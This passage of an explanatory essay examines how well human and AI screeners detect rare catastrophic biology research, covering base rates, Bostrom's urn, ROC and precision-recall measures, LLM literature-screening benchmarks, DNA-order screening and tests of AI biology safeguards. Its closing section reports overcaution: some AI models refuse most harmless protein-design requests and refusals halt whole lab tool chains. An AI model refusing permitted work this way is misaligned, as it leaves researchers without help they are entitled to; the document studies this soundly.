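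Rappert's weakest evidence is a 2007 survey of American scientists. Nearly one in six said they had changed their research in some way because they were worried about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Rappert takes the result as a sign of concern that formal reviews do not pick up. It could also support the opposite view, that reviewers find little because scientists drop their riskiest ideas before writing a proposal.

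The number of projects referred for special federal review has been disputed in a similar way. Agencies were supposed to refer projects that they "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended in 2023 that the health department develop and document a standard for that phrase. NIH had referred only three projects by then. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, took this to suggest that NIH was holding projects back. The GAO official it quoted was more careful and asked for a consistent definition, so that all projects would get the same scrutiny. An unclear standard can lead agencies to refer too few projects or the wrong ones, and we can't tell which happened from a total of three.

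All this makes it plausible that reviewers miss hazards, perhaps most of them, but it doesn't show how many, and Rappert doesn't offer an estimate. He concludes that the counts depend heavily on how people set up their reviews. The 2025 list at NIH supports this, although a longer list of suspected hazards doesn't necessarily contain more real ones.

### Why the record cannot settle it

In most kinds of screening, errors eventually become known. When a patient wrongly cleared of cancer gets ill, doctors can count the miss. Research reviewers rarely get this kind of correction. The only labels for which plans were dangerous come from other reviewers, who share their training and blind spots. Rappert reports that, according to the director of NIH's infectious disease institute, NIH had never concluded in hindsight that it had funded or published something improperly. This offers little reassurance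 without a systematic check of old decisions, and Rappert found no systematic data on what reviews had decided.

Much of the information that does exist is private. GAO found that US health agencies share the outcomes of their reviews with other parts of the government but not with the public. Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) approached 33 organisations for *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, a collection of case studies on how organisations manage these risks. They heard back from 22 and published eight case studies. They found that organisations rarely write their practices down and are reluctant to share them. Some hazards are also so rare that organisations get little practice handling them.

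There have been too few actual disasters to provide a firmer estimate. GAO reviewed the literature on research that makes pathogens more dangerous to people and found no accident, illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from it. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed did not identify one either. The eighth said that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". One of the seven thought a laboratory accident was a possible cause, but that other explanations were possible too. So this kind of research has caused either one catastrophe or none, and experts who have studied the question for years disagree about which.

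Even a perfect count of disasters would not be enough to work out the base rate, because the count depends on the number of dangerous plans multiplied by the risk of each. Thirty years without a pandemic would be surprising if there were ten catastrophic plans a year, each with a 1% chance of causing one. But the chance of thirty quiet years would be about 74% if each of the ten had a 0.1% chance, or if there were only one such plan a year with a 1% chance.

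The rate of the very worst catastrophes is even harder to estimate, because they would leave no one to count them. Suppose research has a 1% chance of killing everyone this century in one world and a 50% chance in another. Anyone still alive at the end of the century in either world will look back on a perfect safety record. Some people would say that survival is still evidence of living in the safer world, since it was about twice as likely there. Others reply that no one could ever have observed anything except survival, so the perfect record is equally certain in both worlds and isn't evidence for either. Philosophers have not settled this argument.

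Survivorship bias only matters here for disasters that leave no observers, or almost none. A laboratory pandemic that killed ten million people would leave billions of witnesses, so the lack of a confirmed one is evidence that such pandemics are not frequent, but it is not comparable evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an influential paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, addresses this kind of uncertainty by comparing invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, meaning that they did harm as well as good. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people have not been especially careful about what they invent.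 They also cannot put a ball back, since a technology cannot be uninvented.

Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Building one takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only governments have managed it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with cheap, ordinary materials. Scientists could not have ruled this out before they had done the physics. This makes screening difficult, because the most important fact about a research plan may be one that neither the researcher nor the reviewer knows yet, as with mousepox.

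A clean record may prove little. Suppose that people have drawn 1,000 balls, none of them black, and that before the first draw they thought every possible share of black balls was equally likely. The chance that the next ball is black is then 1 in 1,002, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is 1,000 in 2,001, or almost exactly 50%.

That result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone else might begin 90% sure that the urn has no black balls and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other possibilities. After the same 1,000 draws, this person would put the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 at about 1 in 18,000. Both people have seen the same draws and done the arithmetic correctly, but when an event has never happened, the estimate depends mostly on what people believed before they started counting.

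The urn is also an imperfect picture of science. Researchers do not draw at random, because they and their funders choose what to work on. Later inventions can make earlier ones safer, as a vaccine does for a virus. And the next thousand inventions may be much more or less dangerous than the last thousand.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains any black balls, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it doesn't. His argument therefore can't supply a base rate for a screener, though it is a good argument against using zero. A black ball is also much more extreme than a catastrophic plan, so there could be ten such plans a year even if the urn contained no black balls.

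Governments sometimes act on theory, before there are any past outcomes to judge by. The 2026 US policy bars federal funding for work on "mirror life", engineered microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the policy, explains that such microbes could in theory threaten all life on Earth and that scientists disagree about the ban. With no past outcomes to draw on, they have to argue about the biology.

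### The rate depends on the pool

The base rate depends on which documents someone puts through the screener. The table shows how the screener from the running example performs on three different pools of documents. The numbers are invented, and all ten catastrophic plans are in the life sciences.

| Pool | Plans | Catastrophic plans in the pool | Base rate | Precision | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
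| All science | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 9 |
| Life sciences | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.89% | 9 |
| Work on listed pathogens | 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 167 | 35% | 5.4 |

Screening only work on the listed pathogens greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, though the false-positive rate would probably be higher in a narrower field, which would cancel some of the gain. But the screener then catches only about half of the ten catastrophic plans, because four involve no listed pathogen and are never screened.

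The real counts vary in much the same way. Among NIH projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins, reviewers judged 1.3% to be dual-use research of concern (DURC). The microbiology journals sent 0.02% of their manuscripts for extra review, a rate nearly 70 times lower. Some of that gap probably comes from reviewers applying different tests, but the NIH pool also contained only projects already selected for using dangerous agents. All ten DURC projects in that pool were among the 381 that NIH funded elsewhere, and none were among the 404 in its own laboratories. That difference may come from the research or from the reviewers, and the figures can't separate the two.

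The usefulness of a pathogen list for screening depends on how well its compilers predicted which agents would be dangerous. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents and toxins on the 2012 US list, so a screener that relied on the list would have missed the best-known example of an unexpected hazard. Musunuri and colleagues noted in 2021 that the list did not cover SARS-CoV-2 either.

By contrast, the new US policy can apply to research on any biological agent, not just those on a list, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. That should bring in hazards the old list left out, but it also adds a huge amount of harmless work, which lowers the base rate and therefore the precision of screening.

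Most of the world's research has never been included in a count like those above. Musunuri and colleagues cite a health security index in which only 1% of countries had adequate review for research with especially dangerous pathogens. The counts above come from a few American, British and Danish organisations that had some kind of review and were willing to talk about it. There is no particular reason to think laboratories elsewhere have the same rate.

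Choosing a pool is also difficult for a single plan, a difficulty statisticians call the reference class problem. The mousepox experiment could be classed as pest control, as genetic modification of a poxvirus, or as an attempt to add an immune-system gene to a virus. Hardly any pest control is catastrophic, so a reviewer who uses that class will start with a tiny probability, while one who uses modified poxviruses will start with a higher one. The narrowest description fits the experiment best, but there may be only a handful of earlier cases like it, too few to give a rate.

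An operator who needs a base rate can at least decide on the pool and what counts as a serious chance, then try several rates. A plausible range might run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Out of 100,000 plans, the running example's screener would flag about 1,089 at the highest rate and about 1,001 at the lowest, so the operator would need almost the same number of reviewers either way. But about 90 of the flagged plans would be catastrophic at the highest rate, and probably one at the lowest.

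## Trading sensitivity against precision, and measuring both

An operator can't change how rare catastrophic research is, but can choose how high a plan must score before the screener flags it. A lower threshold than the one in the running example would flag more of the ten catastrophic plans, along with many more harmless ones, and a higher threshold would flag fewer of both.

### Two overlapping groups of scores

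The standard account of this trade-off is signal detection theory. Much of the early work was on radar, where operators had to tell aircraft from noise. The theory assumes that harmless and hazardous items each produce a range of scores, and that the ranges overlap even though hazardous items score higher on average. For example, a vaccine study on a dangerous virus may score higher than a catastrophic plan written in bland language. Any threshold within the overlap therefore misses some hazards and flags some harmless work.

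In the simplest version, both groups of scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, then measures how well the screener tells the groups apart. Psychologists call this distance *d′* ("d-prime").

We can calculate this distance from the running example's error rates. If 1% of harmless plans score above the threshold, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. If 90% of catastrophic plans score above it, the threshold is also 1.28 standard deviations below the catastrophic average. The averages are therefore about 3.6 standard deviations apart. The table shows how the same screener would perform at three thresholds, measured in standard deviations from the harmless average.

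| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Chance that a plan exactly at the threshold is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 99% | 10% | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 66,000 |
| 2.33 | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 3.72 | 46% | 0.01% | 4.6 | about 10 | 31% | 1 in 11 |

Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.28 would catch, on average, one more catastrophic plan about every 13 months, but would add about 9,000 false alarms a year. Raising it to 3.72 would remove 99% of the false alarms, but the screener would miss more than half of the catastrophic plans. The best setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the scores don't measure.

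The last column shows how much flagged plans differ in their chance of being catastrophic. At the middle threshold, about one in 112 flagged plans is catastrophic, but the chance for a plan that only just reaches the threshold is 1 in 1,500. At the lowest threshold, a borderline plan is less likely to be catastrophic than one picked at random, because its score is closer to the harmless average than to the catastrophic average.

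The bottom row is the least trustworthy because it depends on the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 harmless plans, and real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out. Many screeners also can't be set to a false-positive rate that low. If a screener gives whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and 2% of harmless plans score 5, the operator has to either accept a false-positive rate of at least 2% or flag nothing.

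### Moving the threshold and improving the screener

Changing a screener's threshold can change how many plans it flags, but not how well it distinguishes dangerous plans from harmless ones. Each plan's score stays the same, so lowering the threshold can only add flags and raising it can only remove them. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate therefore rise or fall together. Similarly, a sentry who reports fainter noises in wartime than in peacetime catches more intruders and raises more false alarms without hearing any better.

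To improve both sensitivity and precision, the screener has to separate the two groups more widely. If their averages were 5 standard deviations apart instead of 3.6, the screener could catch 90% of catastrophic plans with only about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of its flags would be right.

One way to increase the separation is to give the screener more information. The screener that Sharma and colleagues built might have separated some worrying papers from harmless ones on the same subject if it had read the methods sections. Another way is to average the scores of two screeners. If each has a separation of 3.6 and their errors are independent, the average has a separation of about 5.1, because some of the errors cancel out. But two language models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes, and averaging would then help much less.

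### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Developers usually report a screener's performance at all thresholds, since they rarely know which one an operator will choose. They most often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, with one point for each threshold. A screener that guessed at random would produce a straight diagonal line, and a perfect one would reach the top left corner.

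The area under the curve reduces all this to one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous item outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. The running example's screener would have an area of 0.995. Even with an area that close to 1, a catastrophic plan would have, on average, about 500 of the pool's 99,990 harmless plans ranked above it.

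*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains why ROC curves mislead when one class is rare. Neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate changes when hazards become rarer, so the curve doesn't change either. In one example, a classifier sorts 20 items with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%. Its precision is 60% when half of the items are positive but only 33% when a quarter are, although its accuracy and its position on the ROC plot are the same in both cases.

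The scale of the plot makes this worse. On a ROC plot 10 centimetres wide, a false-positive rate of 1% is a millimetre from the left edge, and a rate of 0.01% is a hundredth of a millimetre away. With 100,000 harmless items, those rates mean 1,000 false alarms and 10, but the difference is hard to see on the plot.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for sensitivity. In the running example, the curve shows precision falling from 31% at 46% recall to 0.9% at 90% and 0.1% at 99%. The area under the curve is about 0.38, which is still far better than guessing, since random flags would have a precision equal to the base rate of 0.0001. On a test set that was half hazardous, the same screener's area would be above 0.99, so the area means little without the base rate.

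In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion of many textbooks and papers that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure for rare events. They proved that correcting a ranking mistake, where a harmless item sits just above a hazardous one, improves the area under the ROC curve by the same amount wherever the mistake occurs, but improves the area under the precision-recall curve more when the mistake is near the top. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, and that when misses are especially harmful, the measure should favour correcting mistakes among low-scoring items.

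The area under the precision-recall curve depends mostly on the top of the ranking, which matters a great deal in screening for catastrophic research. Moving the highest-ranked of the ten catastrophic plans from second place to first would raise this area by 0.05. Moving the lowest-ranked one from 10,000th place to 1,000th, where a reviewer might reach it, would raise the area by less than 0.001. The area under the ROC curve would rise 9,000 times as much from the second change as from the first.

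McDermott and colleagues also found that tuning a model to maximise the area under the precision-recall curve tends to favour groups in which positive cases are more common. A developer who tuned a screener this way on all of biology might improve it mainly for virology and neglect fields where hazards are rarer.

*Resolving power* (2023) notes that points on the ROC and precision-recall curves correspond one to one, so anyone with the ROC curve and a base rate can work out the precision. The paper also warns that a precision-recall curve measured from a small sample with few positive cases is only a rough estimate of the true curve. Converting a ROC curve doesn't avoid this problem, because the precision then depends on false-positive rates that may be too low for the test to measure.

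### Correcting a probability from a balanced test

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend that a classifier's final test set ideally have the same mix of classes as the population the classifier will be used on. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a test set with ten hazards would need about 100,000 items. Developers are more likely to use equal numbers of hazardous and harmless items, and probabilities calibrated on such a set will be far too high for real use.

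Suppose that on the balanced set, 90% of the items that a screener scores as "90% hazardous" really are hazardous. The odds are 9 to 1. Since the odds before screening were even, the score itself multiplies the odds by 9. Among real plans, the odds before screening are 1 to 9,999, so the same score raises them to 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. The general rule is:

corrected odds = stated odds × (real odds before screening ÷ test-set odds before screening)

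By this rule, a stated probability of 99% becomes about 1%, and 99.9% becomes about 9%. A plan with a stated probability of 99.99% has about an even chance of being catastrophic. An operator who rounded the scores to whole percentages would lose nearly all the useful information.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the base rate used to calculate it. If one plan in 1,000 is catastrophic, the stated 90% becomes about 0.9%; at one in 100,000, it becomes about 0.009%. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it makes no difference to an operator who just reads the thousand highest-scoring plans. It matters to anyone who wants to weigh the probability of a disaster against the harm of delaying the work.

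The rule also assumes that hazardous and harmless items in the test resemble the real ones. If the test compared famous pathogen experiments with plant ecology, a high score would be much stronger evidence of hazard in the test than on real plans. The rule may not suit a probability that a language model gives when asked directly. If the prompt already states that only one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, applying the rule could count that rarity twice.

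### Testing with only a few known hazards

If a screener flags all ten known hazards in a test, its observed sensitivity is 100%, but at the usual 95% confidence level the result shows only that its true sensitivity is at least about 74%. A screener with a true sensitivity of 74% would catch all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. If the screener had caught nine of the ten, the lower limit would be about 61%.

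To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, the screener would have to catch 29 of 29 hazards, and to show 99%, it would have to catch 299 of 299. There may not be 299 published experiments that experts would agree to call catastrophic.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If a screener flags none of *n* harmless items, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n* (the rule of three). Showing a rate below 0.01%, as the strictest setting requires, takes about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. Even a screener with a true rate of 0.005%, half the allowed rate, would screen 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm only about 22% of the time.

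False alarms are the easier of the two errors to measure, even though the sample has to be as large as 30,000 plans. The developer can run the screener on ordinary research plans and have experts read only the ones it flags, since any false alarm must be among them. The experts need to judge those plans correctly, because at the running example's base rate about three of the 30,000 would be catastrophic. A developer who assumed the whole sample was harmless would count any of the three that the screener caught as false alarms.

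Misses are much harder to measure. To collect 29 catastrophic plans by random sampling, experts would have to read about 290,000 plans and recognise every catastrophic one. Developers therefore test their screeners on known hazards.

### Why famous hazards make an easy test

The obvious choices for testing a screener's sensitivity are the mousepox experiment, the transmissible H5N1 studies and the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. All three used well-known viruses, and biosecurity experts have discussed them for years. Some of that discussion is probably in a language model's training data, so a test that includes these papers may partly measure recall. A screener that flags all three may still miss a catastrophic plan that nobody has written about.

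Signal detection theory can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that familiar hazards score 3.6 standard deviations above harmless plans on average, but novel ones score only 2 above. At the middle threshold, the screener would catch 90% of the familiar hazards and 37% of the novel ones. If half of the catastrophic plans that people really submit are novel, its true sensitivity would be about 64%. A test of only familiar hazards would still give 90%, and adding more of them would make the developer more confident in the wrong number. The confidence limits above account for chance variation in the sample, but not for the absence of novel hazards from the test.

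Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A disease test looks more accurate when its makers try it on very sick patients and healthy volunteers than when a doctor uses it on people with vague early symptoms. The intrusion detectors that did worse on new attacks are a similar case.

Developers could ask experts to write new hazardous plans for the test, but a realistic catastrophic plan is dangerous to write down and store. The experts can also include only hazards they have thought of, which rules out surprises like the mousepox result.

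### A measured case: sorting papers for literature reviews

Large labelled collections exist for a task similar to hazard screening. Scientists writing a systematic review, a survey of all the research on a question, first sort thousands of titles and abstracts into relevant and irrelevant. Relevant papers are usually a minority, and missing one is worse than reading an irrelevant one.

*SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) tested nine language models on 34,528 papers that people had already sorted for 24 software engineering reviews. About 12% of the papers were relevant. Each model was given a paper's title and abstract with the review's criteria, and was asked for a yes-or-no decision, a probability and a rating from 1 to 7. Raising the rating needed for inclusion lowered recall from 100% to 23% and increased precision from 12% to 50%. The paper's standard for a useful model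 was finding 95% of the relevant papers with a precision of about 50%, and none of the nine met it.

The yes-or-no answers show the same trade-off between models. The last two columns of the table follow from the published precision and recall, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Implied false-positive rate | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
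| GPT-4.1 mini | 43% | 60% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 56% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 47% | 10% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 40% | 14% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 81% | 19% | 48% | 0.9 |

GPT-4o found 50% more relevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini, but only because it labeled papers relevant more readily. The two were about equally good at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones. Of the models in the table, only GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, was clearly worse at this.

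A separation of 1.5 is far below the 3.6 in the running example. A research screener with that separation would have to flag about 41,000 harmless plans a year to catch nine of the ten catastrophic ones. The comparison may be too harsh. A systematic review starts from a keyword search, so even the irrelevant papers are on roughly the right subject, whereas most harmless research plans look nothing like a pandemic hazard.

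Newer models have not clearly done better on this task. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested eight of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of 1,726 of the same papers. The newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers on average, compared with 49% for seven older ones, but their precision was a little higher. A stricter inclusion threshold would have much the same effect. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they may be able to do better.

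A handful of positive cases also gives little information about recall. One review contributed only one relevant paper to the sample. Every model found it, so the measured recall for that review was 100%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 100%.

Agreement between models is little reassurance either. On the full set of papers, the models' decisions agreed closely (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Huotala and colleagues point out that this could mean the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, combining their scores would add little.

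Choosing a model by its accuracy could mean missing most or all of the relevant papers. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed an earlier test in which the model gemma:7b was 96% accurate on a medical review but found none of its 172 relevant papers. In the largest of the software engineering reviews, with 9,695 papers, the most accurate model missed 63% of the relevant ones. The model that scored best when each miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm missed only 6%.

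Performance depended more on the review than on the model, at least among the larger models. Recall averaged over all nine models in the original test ranged from 28% in one review to 86% in another. In a review where only about 1% of the papers were relevant, the models' precision was 3%.

Results from materials science are much better. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three topics in that field. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of relevant papers found and the share of irrelevant papers correctly rejected. The best model scored between 96% and 98% on each topic. If it made both kinds of error equally often, its separation was about 3.8, slightly better than that of the screener in the running example.

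That test used only 200 to 440 labelled papers per topic. Even if a model wrongly flagged none of 440 irrelevant papers, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. One model from the test flagged 15 of 2,533 papers as relevant in a search for work on extracting lithium with one family of materials. A false-positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 17 false alarms there, so the test alone can't show that most of those 15 flags were right.

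One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was in both tests of newer models. It missed 61% of the relevant software engineering papers, but its balanced accuracy was at least 93% on every materials topic. The most likely reason is that the software review's criteria are vaguer, and it is easier to tell whether a paper is about extracting lithium with a particular material. Deciding whether a plan is catastrophic is probably more like applying the software review's criteria.

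## What automated screeners flag in practice

Developers have run automated screeners on real preprints, DNA orders, funding proposals and questions to AI models. Nearly all of their studies report how many items the screener flagged or refused. Fewer could check whether its decisions were right, often because nobody had labelled the items beforehand.

### A thousand biology preprints

Sharma and colleagues ran the test closest to the running example. They started with 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. Their keyword filter kept 2,361 of them (4.5%). GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these and flagged 232.

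If those 1,000 were typical, GPT-4.1 would have flagged about 548 of the 2,361, or about 1% of all the preprints, which happens to be almost the same flag rate as in the running example. This estimate also assumes that the model would have flagged none of the 50,352 preprints that the filter discarded. If it had flagged 1% of those, the overall rate would be about 2%.

Many flags seem to depend on which pathogen a paper is about. GPT-4.1 flagged 142 papers on the three criteria for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, 114 on the nine DURC criteria, and 53 on the five criteria for operational detail, with some papers in more than one group. Of the 142, 86 did not reach the threshold on any DURC criterion, although those criteria include greater virulence, airborne spread and gain-of-function work. The most likely explanation is that the first pandemic criterion covers any research involving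 a pathogen that could spread widely, so a vaccine study on SARS-CoV-2 could score 3 on that criterion alone.

The prompt encourages flags of this kind. It instructs the model to count "contextual" evidence, such as the choice of an animal model, as well as reported results, and context alone can be enough for a 3. In the prompt's worked example, a study of how well several strains of H5N1 bird flu spread between hamsters gets a 3 for enhancement because differences in transmission imply that the virus could adapt.

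Sharma and colleagues discuss one paper that their screener flagged, about a bat coronavirus, and call its public health aim legitimate. They state that they are not arguing that flagged preprints are dangerous. They were looking for "dual-use-adjacent" knowledge, a broader category than DURC and far broader than catastrophic research.

To check that it didn't flag ordinary work, the screener was also run on 500 random biology preprints that the filter had discarded and 500 random papers from arXiv, a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. Averaged over all 17 criteria, the discarded preprints scored 0.020 and the arXiv papers 0.001, compared with 1.162 for preprints that had passed the filter. The screener clearly responds to subject matter. The controls barely test the harder task of telling dangerous virology from harmless virology, because preprints that name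 the listed viruses had passed the filter and so were not among the discarded ones.

The paper gives average scores for the controls but not the number of flags. An average of 0.020 over 17 criteria is 0.34 points per paper. A flag takes at least 3 points, so the screener could have flagged at most 11% of the discarded preprints. The true share is probably much lower, since most of those points likely came from scores of 1 or 2, but a few per cent would be consistent with the averages.

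It is also unclear which model scored the controls. The team used two models, GPT-4.1 and the freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b. On preprints that had passed the filter, gpt-oss-120b gave an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. With the same rubric and threshold, it would presumably have flagged far fewer papers.

GPT-4.1's judgements also varied between runs. The team compared its three runs using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. It is hard to tell which judgements were stable because the paper names some criteria inconsistently. The fourth, for example, is "altered host range" in the definitions and "enhanced transmissibility" in the agreement results. High agreement also wouldn't show that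 the judgements were correct, since a model could wrongly flag the same vaccine study in all three runs.

Only human labels could show how many of the 232 flags were right, and the study has no large-scale human validation, so the screener's precision is unknown. We can still estimate an upper limit on its precision for catastrophic research. At the running example's base rate, about 5 of the 52,713 preprints would be catastrophic. Even if the screener caught all 5, they would make up less than 1% of its roughly 548 flags.

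Journal editors at Nature flagged 28 of 74,000 biological submissions from 2005 to 2008, or about 0.04%. The screener's rate is about 27 times as high. The pools differ because Nature's submissions predate COVID-19, which filled the servers with coronavirus research. The editors also had whole manuscripts and were probably applying a stricter test. The gap could come from hazards the editors missed, false alarms by the screener, or simply different criteria.

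### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have screened customers' requests for well over a decade. Laboratories need synthetic DNA for vaccines and diagnostic tests, but it can also be a starting point for building a virus. Under an industry protocol described in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, member companies compare gene orders with a database of regulated pathogens. They supply genes from those pathogens only to laboratories that can show they do legitimate research.

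According to *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with DNA providers and others in the field, provider staff review any sequence flagged because its closest match is a sequence of concern. They then ask the customer for an export licence, or for evidence of a legitimate use and suitable biosafety measures, before filling or cancelling the order.

About 5% of orders raise a flag, and one flag can take several hours to review, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. An expert has to decide whether the match is real and then check the customer. At that rate, a company with 100,000 orders a year would have 5,000 flags. If each took three hours, reviewing them would take 15,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for eight or nine people.

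Screening software costs much less than human review. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the tools as generally cheap and the review as work for highly skilled staff. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a customer-checking cost of £0.95 per gene-length order. If that is an average over all orders and 5% of them raise a flag, each flag costs about £19 to clear, which would not pay for several hours of an expert's time. Either most flags take much less time or the two figures describe different companies. In the study's trial, on 41 customer profiles, checking by hand cost about $14 per customer, compared with $1.18 with help from a language model.

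Many flags correctly identify a sequence of concern in a harmless customer's order. In June 2025 NIST, the US government's standards agency, ordered three small pieces of DNA designed to help laboratories test for mpox and smallpox. The provider flagged the order because it contained smallpox sequence, and required NIST to go through further customer checks.

The most detailed figures come from *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026), which describes SecureDNA, a free screener that looks for exact matches to short stretches of controlled sequences and to predicted variants of those stretches. Baum and colleagues ran it on more than 150,000 genes and shorter fragments that companies in the USA, Europe and China had already made for customers.

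About 4% of the sequences contained at least one match. Most of those matches also occur in unregulated organisms, so SecureDNA ignored them. It labelled another 0.45% as common laboratory parts, such as a widely used genetic switch that comes from a human virus. That left 0.85% with a match to a controlled organism or a human virus. SecureDNA would have refused about a third of these, or 0.27% of all sequences, and issued only an alert for the rest. A screener that flagged every match would have flagged about 4%, close to the industry's 5%.

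Thirty of the refusals were false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,000. Controlled sequences made up about 1 in 400 of the total. Because this base rate was about 13 times the false-positive rate, about 93% of the refusals were correct.

The 93% is the precision for finding controlled DNA. As with the flag on the opiate yeast, whether a refusal is a false alarm depends on what the screening is meant to find. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 legitimate requests a day worldwide for controlled sequences, alongside about 4 false alarms. If the screening were meant to find customers who want to cause a pandemic, nearly all of those 54 refusals would be false alarms. SecureDNA therefore lets a biosafety officer approve a laboratory in advance for the agents it works with, so its orders go through without a separate check each time.

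The developers ran the test and labelled the matches themselves. They report no false alarms from any sequence in GenBank, the main public database, but a result close to zero was almost guaranteed because they had built the system by removing every stretch that also appeared in GenBank's unregulated sequences. All 30 false alarms came from viral strains or mutants missing from that database. They also report no misses among the controlled sequences in the sample, but the sample included only DNA that the companies had already agreed to make, so it left out any order that the companies' own screening had stopped.

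### Biology safeguards on AI models

An AI company's biology safeguard screens questions instead of plans. It may be a separate filter or part of the model's training. When it flags a question, the model usually refuses to answer and no reviewer reads the question, so a false alarm leaves a researcher without an answer.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set describe the same task but target different proteins. The first targets an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from an agent under the strictest controls. Each model received each request five times, and a panel of three other language models classified the answers. Refusing the first request counts as a false positive.

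Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 refused 0.6% of the requests, while Kimi K2.6 refused about 95%. Only two-thirds of the requests involved a pathogen or toxin, so Kimi must have refused more than four-fifths of the harmless ones.

A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of a good safeguard. Weidener and colleagues preferred to subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh for overall refusals but had the largest difference, 0.79, which means it refused at most 21% of the harmless requests. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 65% lower than for earlier versions. It did no better on the riskiest requests, and the difference most likely fell because it refused more harmless ones.

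The recorded reason for 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models was a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests a small set of standard refusals rather than the model reasoning about each case. If so, anyone measuring the false-positive rate would have to test the company's whole service, including any filters.

Not all of the riskiest requests are hazards, however. The paper's example is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which a scientist working on an antidote might want, so refusing it may be another false alarm. To measure sensitivity more clearly, the team wrote 15 separate requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, and three refused only about 1%. Fifteen requests are too few to show much about rarer or subtler hazards.

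A refusal can also do more damage than one missing answer, because laboratories increasingly use language models to run chains of design tools, and a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. Weidener and colleagues mention an earlier test of this kind where three of six models refused every task.

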